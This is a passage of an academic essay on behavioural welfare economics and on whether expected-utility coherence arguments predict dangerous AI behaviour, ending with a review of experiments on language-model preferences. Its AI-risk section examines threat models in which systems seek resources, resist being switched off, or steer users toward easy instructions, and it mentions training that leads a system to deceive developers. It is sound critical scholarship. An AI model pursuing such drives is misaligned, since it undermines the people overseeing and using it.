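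Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence about the shell, but the inner agent's consistent preferences are an assumption, and nobody has described the mental process that would produce them. Kahneman had already made the underlying point in 1996, that a choice fitting the theory of rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as one that doesn't.

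To test the idea, they imagine a customer called Joe and a second person, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that these facts don't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front, as Joe does. He could make himself consistent by adopting an arbitrary preference for fruit, but the cafeteria director would learn nothing about Joe from that preference.

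A defender might identify the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, our slow, deliberate thinking, and blame errors on the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty. We have no reason to assume that it can produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

Hausman views preferences as total comparative evaluations, which implies that they should be transitive and unaffected by irrelevant details. But he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, and in those cases the display can determine the choice. In a later exchange, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

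Their argument allows that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest, and we can say that they would rather pay less without a theory of the inner agent. According to Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sunstein's answer to the critique is roughly that the important cases are equally obvious, so economists can help people without first defining "error". That is a fair answer for tariffs, but not for cake and fruit, where the customer has no measure like price by which one option is plainly better.

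### Which choice was the mistake?

Even if people have consistent latent preferences, inconsistent choices don't show what those preferences are. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug were willing to sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the results don't show whether owners overvalue it, choosers undervalue it, or both figures are wrong.

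As with the Allais choices, a planner can't tell from the inconsistency alone which answer to correct. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that a behavioural welfare economist needs evidence that a person made a mental error in forming one particular preference, not just proof that the person has broken a requirement of rationality.

Prospect theory does not provide that evidence by itself. The experiments show only that people respond more strongly to losses than to gains. Calling this response a bias takes a further judgement, which someone who minds losing what she has could reject. If loss aversion is a bias, the owners of the mugs are wrong, $3.12 is the better figure, and the patient's true utility is 0.29.

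### Bernheim's alternative

The economist Douglas Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" are fictions, at least if economists think they exist in people's heads before anyone asks about them. He thinks that we weigh the many aspects of our experience only when we have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with the setting. He also points out that the usual definitions are circular, since economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and identify true preferences by excluding mistaken choices.

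In his view, a model that predicts choices perfectly also cannot establish what is good for people. Suppose that everyone picks the option that scores highest on one measure, among those that reach some minimum on another. One economist may call the first measure "how noticeable the option is" and the second "how good it is", and conclude that people settle for the first thing they notice that is good enough. Another may swap the labels and conclude that people pick the best of the things they notice. The two economists predict the same choices but disagree about who is better off.

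Bernheim therefore defines mistakes more narrowly. He distinguishes "direct" judgements, which are about things a person wants for their own sake, from "indirect" judgements, which are about the means to them. In one example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers it as holding bananas, but the yellow box holds pears and the red box holds apples. Her indirect judgement about the boxes rests on a factual error, so an analyst can disregard it without questioning her taste in fruit.

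After setting such mistakes aside, Bernheim allows the remaining choices to conflict. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the most someone will pay for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the seller puts the question, the analyst concludes that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person. If one person gave both median values for the mug, a scheme that supplied it for $2 would make that person better off and one that charged $8 would not. The analyst could not tell whether a scheme that charged $5 would.

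Bernheim's method does not require choices to satisfy independence, so it does not correct the Allais choices. If someone understands all four gambles and always takes Gamble 1 over 2 and Gamble 4 over 3, a planner should follow both choices, because the person never reverses either one. If the ticket table leads the same person to take Gamble 3 over 4, the method no longer tells the planner which gamble in that pair is better for them.

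*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that approaches of this kind differ mainly over which of two principles to use when inferring what is good for people. One requires that a person's welfare ranking not depend on context, and the other is consumer sovereignty. Bernheim's approach leans towards consumer sovereignty and leaves some questions unanswered as a result.

Sugden objects that even Bernheim's idea of a mistake relies on reasoning that people may not use. He criticises an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues described the same investment either by its final payout or by its rate of return. For example, $100 at 7 per cent a year grows to about $197 in ten years, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest might expect $170. If people who don't understand compound interest value the two descriptions differently, the researchers trust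 the value they give to the plain payout. Sugden replies that payouts and rates of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. A person with no training in finance may never have estimated the payout from the rate of return, and so may not have made a false estimate.

Bernheim's argument is stronger if Norma believes that she will get $170, because she is then wrong about how much money she will receive. If 7 per cent merely sounds attractive to her, Sugden's point is harder to answer. Thoma, in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), argues that Bernheim's framework survives the critique if we understand latent preferences as those a person would reach by well-informed reasoning from their present interests. Sugden answers that what matters to a person may change with the setting as easily as a choice of snack does.

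### Consent, the axioms and regret

The patient with the damaged spine can consent to the correction. Bell and colleagues wrote about helping people who fall short of rationality but "aspire to" it, and someone who hires a decision analyst has asked for her answers to be tested. The analyst can show her the calculations with 0.50 and with 0.42. She may say she had pictured the chance of never walking again as larger than it was, which is a reason to accept the correction. If she says she understood the chance and doesn't want to take the risk, the analyst should not overrule her.

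An unconscious patient can't take part in that conversation, and the cafeteria customer doesn't know about it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker accept the axioms and regard expected utility as the right normative model, so they think the doctor should apply it for the unconscious patient even when the patient's answers don't fit it. A doctor who accepts Buchak's view would have no reason to do this. Even a doctor who accepts the axioms would need a separate theory of error to decide which of the patient's answers to adjust.

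Economists who promise to respect people's own judgements need evidence that people regard the choices to be corrected as mistakes. Thaler has said that he and Sunstein only want to reduce "what people would themselves call errors". By that test, the 2026 experiments by Bayle, Dubois and Varaine and by Herweg and colleagues give more support to correcting violations of transitivity than to correcting Allais choices. Many people stand by their Allais choices, so a policy that corrected these choices across a population would override many decisions that people do not consider errors.

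Sunstein's *Behavioral welfare economics* treats respect for people's choices as a presumption that planners can override with evidence about people's welfare, for example when people risk an early death for something that isn't nearly worth it. This approach may justify some policies, but it no longer uses the standard of welfare "as judged by themselves", and it needs an account of a good life that neither the axioms nor the experiments provide.

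Predicted regret is a poor guide for planners, because 22 of every 100 patients who have the spinal operation will end up unable to walk, and many of them will wish they had refused, however sensible the decision was. People's later reports can also mislead in the opposite direction. Bernheim notes that patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, say they are about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to have it reversed.

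It would be better to ask before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could find people who gave the same survey answers as the unconscious patient, explain the corrected and uncorrected calculations to them, and ask which one they would want a doctor to follow.

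## Arguments about AI risk: from the standard to the prediction

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that sufficiently capable machines will meet the standard of expected utility theory, unlike the people whom decision analysts advise, and that we can therefore predict something about their behaviour before anyone has built them. These writers rely on the same money pumps and Allais choices that economists use in debating what is rational for people.

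The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented an early version at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Put together, it goes like this:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent is open to sure losses.
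2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid sure losses.
3. So they will behave as if they maximise expected utility.
4. A capable system that maximises expected utility is dangerous if its utilities differ from ours.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives one reason for the fourth step. Most goals require physical and computing resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore try to get resources, whatever its goals are. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives" because they would appear in systems with very different goals.

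Yudkowsky ends his essay by giving the same answer to two questions. The first is what framework to use when checking whether your own decisions make sense, and Savage used his axioms for this purpose. The second is what a very advanced machine would probably look like to us. A standard for our own decisions answers the second question only if machines will meet it, and step 2 is meant to supply that premise.

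Friedman and Savage needed a premise of the same kind in 1952, when they used the appeal of the axioms to argue that people follow them. They assumed that people rarely act against principles they accept, and the experiments count against this. Step 2 requires only that the machine, its developers or its competitors get rid of whatever causes losses, whether or not the machine accepts any principle. It is more like Friedman's argument that markets eliminate firms that don't maximise profits.

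### Is the first step a theorem?

Yudkowsky supports step 1 with a family of "coherence theorems", which he thinks all connect sure losses with inconsistent preferences. In his example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated because another available strategy, refusing every trade, would have left her strictly better off. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges fits her trades, since she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3. He says in a footnote that his examples are only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

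The theorems mathematicians have proved don't establish step 1. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about trades or losses. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique of Omohundro, misses this. It objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to maximise expected utility, but it also says the theorem proves that anyone who doesn't maximise is exploitable.

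Dutch book theorems show that a bettor whose probabilities break certain rules will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they restrict only the bettor's probabilities, not preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. Roughly, it shows that if no other rule for acting on observations dominates yours, yours maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that a machine's preferences will be.

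Step 1 therefore rests on separate money-pump arguments for each axiom. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* gives arguments it calls compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. The philosopher Adam Bales explains the difficulty with continuity in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the most detailed examination of the AI argument. An agent that violates continuity might refuse to accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent chance of that outcome, a 0.01 per cent chance, or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent's risk falls each time it pays. Bales thinks an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might well behave like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

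Yudkowsky uses a version of the common ratio problem to show how violating independence can lose a person money. A coin toss decides whether there will be any prize. If there is, a switch determines what it will be. Setting A pays $1 million for certain, and setting B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, A therefore amounts to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people prefer B before the toss and A after it. If the switch starts at A, such a person pays a penny to move it to B before the toss, and another penny to move it back if the coin allows a prize. However the coin lands, they end up worse off than if they had left the switch at A.

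The person loses the pennies only if they treat each decision separately. Someone who foresees wanting to switch back won't pay the first penny. Someone who sticks to a plan, like Machina's mother with her one toss of the coin, will pay once and keep the gamble they wanted. *a confusion about preference orderings* points out a related ambiguity in money pump arguments. "The agent prefers A to B" can mean that the agent ranks A above B, or that it will move from B to A but never from A to B. An agent that can plan may rank A above B and still move from A to B, because doing so may lead to something better later. The money pump argument works best against agents that can't plan ahead, so it is an odd basis for predicting the behaviour of highly capable machines.

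Gustafsson answers this with arguments that use a principle called decision-tree separability, which implies that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. If that is right, a rational agent can't stick to a plan merely because of risks that are now in the past. But this is a principle of rationality, so we could accept it for rational people and still think engineers might build a machine that keeps to its plans.

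The dispute over independence has continued in 2026. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March, argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable. Its preferred replacement is ergodicity economics, which evaluates a gamble by what happens to one agent's wealth over time. (In the best-known case, where each gamble multiplies the agent's wealth, this ranks gambles the same way as expected utility with the logarithm of wealth, so it doesn't always depart from the theory.) By contrast, *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026), also from March, argues that under very general conditions, any agent who responds to Ellsberg's urn by avoiding unknown probabilities will make a series of choices that gives something up for no gain.

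### Preferences with gaps

Completeness has caused the most trouble for the AI argument. Suppose an AI system that manages a museum's collection has no preference between a certain painting and a certain manuscript, and still has none when $1,000 is added to one of them. If it had been indifferent between the two, it would now prefer the one with the money. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

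The money pump for completeness is meant to exploit the gap. The museum owns the painting, and a dealer offers the manuscript for it. The system has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The dealer then offers the painting back for the manuscript and $1,000, and again the system may accept. If it accepts both trades, the museum ends up with the painting and $1,000 less.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises a simple way out proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The system can follow a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the painting for the manuscript, it will refuse to trade the manuscript for the painting minus $1,000. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer that offer to the manuscript. The system avoids the loss even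 though its preferences are still incomplete.

This is a counterexample to step 1 as a prediction. Thornley took no position on whether rational agents must have complete preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject completeness as a norm. They note that many decision theorists require only that someone could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without creating a contradiction. If they are right, the argument fails even for perfectly rational machines.

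Bales suspects that an argument for completeness can still succeed when the aim is only to model behaviour from the outside, but whether it does depends on what the model may include. A museum system that has given up the painting for the manuscript will refuse to take the painting back at a cost of $1,000, but one that started with the manuscript may accept the same trade. A utility function based only on what the museum ends up owning can't fit both. We would have to treat "the painting at a cost of $1,000" as a different outcome when the system has previously turned the painting down, and redescribing outcomes that freely lets a utility function fit any behaviour.

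Developers may even want to leave gaps in an AI's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns rewards for carrying out users' instructions and maximises its total reward across all tasks. Since easy instructions earn more reward, it has an incentive to persuade users to give easy ones. An assistant with no preference between tasks might do each one well without trying to influence which it gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to Thornley's work on incomplete preferences for a way to build such an assistant.

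### Will capable systems avoid sure losses?

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, someone would still have to show that advanced AI systems won't be exploitable. Bales sets out the best case for this. Developers work hard to make AI systems capable, keep the versions that do well, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this work should tend to remove exploitability.

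Bales doubts that the effort would go that far. Company boards are under strong competitive pressure, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote, presumably because nobody is pumping money out of them or because the advantages of voting outweigh the danger.

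A violation of the axioms harms a system only if someone exploits it or events happen to produce the sequence of choices an exploiter would have offered. An exploiter would have to know the system's preferences and control something it wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that competition eliminates traders who try to live off money pumps, which protects the people they would have exploited. Satisfying the axioms also does little to protect against other kinds of loss. Fraudsters lie to their victims, and better-informed investors profit from less-informed ones, whether or not the victims' preferences are transitive.

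Work spent on removing violations of the axioms could instead go into teaching the system about financial markets, which might save it more money. Full consistency may also be impossible to achieve in practice. Nobody can calculate the best choice in a sufficiently detailed model of the world, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a feasible amount of time. An agent with such a utility function can approximate the maximum and accept some inconsistency, or it can insist on consistency and give up on getting even approximately what it originally wanted. The second option meets the standard better but may serve the agent's own goals worse.

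An AI system that designs its successor may prefer not to make it consistent either. Bales imagines a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor's preferences transitive, the system has to change one of them, perhaps by having the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, an option its designer ranks lower.

None of this shows that advanced systems will be easy to exploit. Bales settles on a weaker claim, that development will push AI systems towards behaving like agents that can't be exploited, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a real risk of exploitation. The claim is plausible, but it allows a system to violate independence in choices that rarely come up.

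Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He replies that if a machine much more intelligent than us goes in circles only because the calculation is too hard, we won't be able to see it doing so, and we may do best to treat its preferences as if they were consistent. That seems reasonable as advice to someone hoping to trick the machine, but it is a claim about what we can detect. A beginner who can't find any mistakes in a grandmaster's play still can't infer from this what the grandmaster wants outside the game.

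### From "as if" to a real goal

Step 3 is an "as if" claim, as Yudkowsky makes clear. His example is Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If Robert succeeds, he will behave as if he put a consistent price on a life, because otherwise he could save more people by moving money from one use to another. But if he approves every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and has none in between, his behaviour fits a price of $510,000 just as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky concludes that the argument proves nothing about any number in Robert's head.

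We can fear a machine's utilities only if we think they do more than describe its behaviour. Omohundro's drives appear only if the system has a goal that resources would help it achieve. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reconstructs it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021).

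Take any system at all, such as a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. Let h be the entire history of the world up to some moment and a an action the robot could take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise

Over 1,000 moments the robot scores 1,000, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility. But it has no use for money or computers, since it would lose points by doing anything to get them. "It behaves as if it maximises expected utility" is therefore true of every possible machine, including harmless ones, and step 4 doesn't follow. An argument that goes straight from the theorems to dangerous goals changes the meaning of "maximises expected utility" from fitting a formula to trying to bring something about.

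Defenders can reply that they never meant to derive goals from the theorems. *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind Omohundro's talk, defines an AI system as something that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Yudkowsky says that logic doesn't prove that Robert wants to save lives. On this reading, the argument assumes a machine that already has goals for the world, and concludes that it will pursue them consistently if it is good enough at achieving them.

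This version doesn't equivocate, and the twitching robot is no objection to it. But it assumes the most worrying part of the conclusion. Bales's example of a goal that would produce Omohundro's drives is a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system with this goal has a reason to acquire computers and to stay switched on. A translation program whose goal concerns only its present sentence has no such reason, although it may be just as consistent.

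Once we know that a system has a goal like the chess player's, it hardly matters whether its preferences satisfy independence. For any number of games, more computers would raise its chance of winning at least that many. Every decision rule that respects stochastic dominance favours such an improvement, including the one Buchak defends for people who make the Allais choices. Bales likewise wonders whether we would learn more from an AI system's goals than from the expected utility formula, though he would keep the formula as one model among several.

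### Pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks Shah's objection proves less than many people believe. It shows that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but coherence only has to make some behaviour more likely to be useful for prediction. She also argues that if the twitching robot has preferences inside it, and twitches because they conflict, it has a reason to change, whatever utility function an observer invents to describe its behaviour as perfectly coherent.

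She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are parked now, but we expect the second one to drive off once the argument is over.

In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants the user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though we could describe it as wanting exactly this sequence of purchases.

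Grace says such waste could lead the system to reform its own preferences, its developers to correct them, or more coherent systems to outcompete it. She expects a reformed system to want roughly what it wanted before, with less conflict, and not to acquire unrelated aims. A system that had valued a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones would probably settle on about twelve. Since it would no longer work against itself, it would pursue its original aims more effectively, and Grace thinks this makes it at least slightly more dangerous.

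Grace's argument is mentalist, in the sense used in the debate about revealed preference, because it makes coherence depend on a system's inner states as well as its choices. This answers Shah, but she still has to say which inner states count. Richard Ngo, whom Grace and Zhi-Xuan et al. both list on Shah's side, argued in 2019 that coherent behaviour in the real world is not a clear concept. The axioms apply to preferences over a given set of options. For a machine made of millions of numbers, someone first has to say what the options are and which parts of the machine amount to preferring one of them. Grace admits that she isn't sure exactly when something inside a system is a preference. She suggests that it should tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which makes behaviour the test again.

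AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, lists what has to be true before the possibility of loss changes a system from within:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to be worth dealing with.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that the whole series of trades was good, since each of them was.
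- It is able to change its preferences.

People often fail the first condition, as Savage did when he first heard Allais's gambles. Grace cites the Allais choices as evidence that the pressure can be weak, because hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't removed them. She adds that computers have quickly achieved some things that took evolution a very long time, so the human record isn't a reliable guide to how quickly machines would change. She concludes that the pressure exists and that nobody knows how strong it is. Neither Shah's construction nor the missing theorem refutes this modest empirical claim.

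### What training would have to produce

In more recent exchanges, defenders have relied more on how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to higher scores. If the score depends on the final result of a long task, a system that wastes resources going in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. On this view, we should expect effective agents because developers select for them, just as natural selection has produced living things that mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

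This is a better bridge premise than the general appeal to capability in step 2, because it relies on training, a process that researchers can study. It resembles the good part of Friedman's comparison with the billiard player, since training, like practice, removes behaviour that fails. The comparison also shows a limit, because the player's skill is evidence about what he will do at a billiard table, not about how he chooses a pension. Bales notes that training works in particular environments, so we might expect a system to approximate expected utility maximisation in similar environments but not everywhere.

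The argument for danger also depends on several facts that no theorem establishes. Developers would have to reward results in the world more than, say, following instructions at each step. Training would have to produce an internal representation of those results that guides the system towards them in unfamiliar situations, rather than a large set of useful habits, which could earn the same score. The system's goal would also have to extend well beyond the task. A system whose goal is for one program to pass its tests by five o'clock has much less use for extra power than one whose goal is for as many programs as possible to pass, with no time limit.

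All of this could be true. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long projects by themselves, and such systems may well be easier to train if they pursue results flexibly. But evidence for this would come from studying training methods and the systems they produce, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend as an alternative to reasoning from expected utility theory. Other arguments for AI risk, such as those about human misuse or about how training could lead a system to deceive its developers, don't depend on the four steps.

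Researchers could also directly test AI systems in situations unlike those in training to see whether the systems are becoming more coherent. They would need to fix the list of outcomes in advance, because otherwise even the twitching robot would count as perfectly coherent.

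## Does expected utility describe present AI systems?

Researchers have begun such tests, mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Before today's language models, the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as an attempt to build the perfectly rational agent of economics, and suggested that AI systems may satisfy economists' assumptions better than people do. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that AI researchers start by asking what the objectives are and what to optimise. If someone writes a program to maximise a stated objective, the theory's prediction of its behaviour nearly follows from the design. But nobody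 writes a utility function into a language model, so only tests can show whether its choices fit one.

The first results were mixed. In 2023 Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose how to spend a series of budgets, and found that its choices mostly, but not always, satisfied the axioms of revealed preference. The same year, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested a version of the same model on the Allais choices. The model violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction to most people.

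### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that language models have utilities comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who tested 23 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted this formula to the results:

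P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula predicted new choices more accurately for models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two were closer in more capable models.

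This test of lotteries is in one way stricter than the axioms. It derives utilities from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and an agent could satisfy every axiom even if a lottery's utility, measured this way, didn't equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If the two are equal, the model ranks lotteries by expected utility. But a model can make Allais choices even when the average error is small, because those choices are between gambles that are nearly equally attractive.

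So far this supports only an "as if" claim. Mazeika and colleagues also used a linear probe, a simple formula, to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models the probe predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. This is some evidence that an internal quantity causes choices, but a model trained on millions of opinions about illness and money may contain information about how good people consider an outcome without using it to choose. A stronger test would be to change the internal quantity and check whether the choices change as predicted.

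### The order of the options

Critics soon found that some models' answers depended heavily on which option came first. Mazeika and colleagues replied that models choose by position when they are indifferent between the options. For example, when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better when answers were averaged over the two orders.

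The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on more than position, but it doesn't establish indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it kept answering "A" at both $2,500 and $4,000, its preferences would have a gap, like those of the museum system that had no preference between a painting and a manuscript. The amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish a gap from indifference, and averaging gives 50–50 in both cases.

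Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar effect in 12 models. They described investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and asked each model to choose one by answering with a single letter. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, which fits the indifference explanation. Once they corrected for position, every model respected dominance perfectly, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.

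However, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster count this as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom. The violations mostly affected how strongly a model favoured an option, not which one it ranked higher. For the open models, Buchanan and Foster read utilities directly from the scores that the network gives to the letters "A" and "B". These scores produce the choice, but a network computes such scores for any answer, including answers to factual questions, so they are weak evidence of a preference in the mentalist's sense.

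### Wording and cycles

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different labels and several phrasings of the question. But their standard question calls the options "observations about the state of the world", and critics objected that a model may therefore judge which would be better news. For example, news that a patient has received a malaria drug is good, but it also reveals that somebody had malaria. Translating the question doesn't remove this ambiguity.

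Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also challenge the assumption that each model has a single ranking with some noise around it. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If one ranking with equal noise on every item explained the answers, a model that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

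Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, so breaking that rule doesn't refute their formula. A cycle in a model's majority choices does refute it, because under the formula the outcome with the higher average utility should win more than half the time. In one dilemma about a runaway car, the model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

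Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time, much as three directors with consistent preferences can produce a cycle by voting. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, but in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking was enough. They claim only that models choose as if they used such a mixture. Similar inconsistencies appeared in questions about populations and half-lives, where a cycle is a factual mistake, so competing values need not explain every cycle.

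### Choices between gambles

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence in several small models. "Reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, complied more often than others. But the questions about continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so they partly measured whether it could follow an instruction. Their example of an independence question was also too easy:

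| Option | 67% chance | 33% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 |
| B | $20 | $10 |

A dominates B, so even someone who follows the cube rule and makes the Allais choices would answer correctly. Testing the independence axiom requires problems for which expected utility and its rivals give different answers.

Tak and colleagues also report that most models almost always bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture. In their example, the model wins only if the ball is red. Choosing the known urn is consistent with expected utility if the model assigns red a probability below one half in the other urn. To produce Ellsberg's paradox, the model would also have to choose the known urn when black wins.

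In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people variations on three pairs of gambles, without telling them what to aim for. They compared the answers with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. It was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, and 0.14 for people. The order of the options and whether they were worded as gains or losses barely affected the reasoning models' answers, but strongly affected those of the conversational models.

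Ranking gambles by average payoff is a special case of expected utility, so this result is good evidence that the formula fits reasoning models on gambles of this kind. It doesn't show that their choices reflect a preference for money, because a question that lists payoffs and percentages looks like an arithmetic exercise. Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the two groups. When the models saw past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, all of them moved away from choosing the highest average payoff, though the reasoning models usually moved less.

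The measured attitude to risk also varies between experiments. All 12 models in the portfolio test were risk averse. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models' choices broadly followed average payoffs, but most took a sure sum over a gamble with an equal average payoff. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54 per cent of the time even when its average payoff was lower than the sure sum. These results don't contradict one another, because the experiments used different models and questions. But to show that a model has a stable utility curve, researchers would have to measure the curve with one kind of question and use it to predict answers to another kind, as Friedman and Savage proposed for people.

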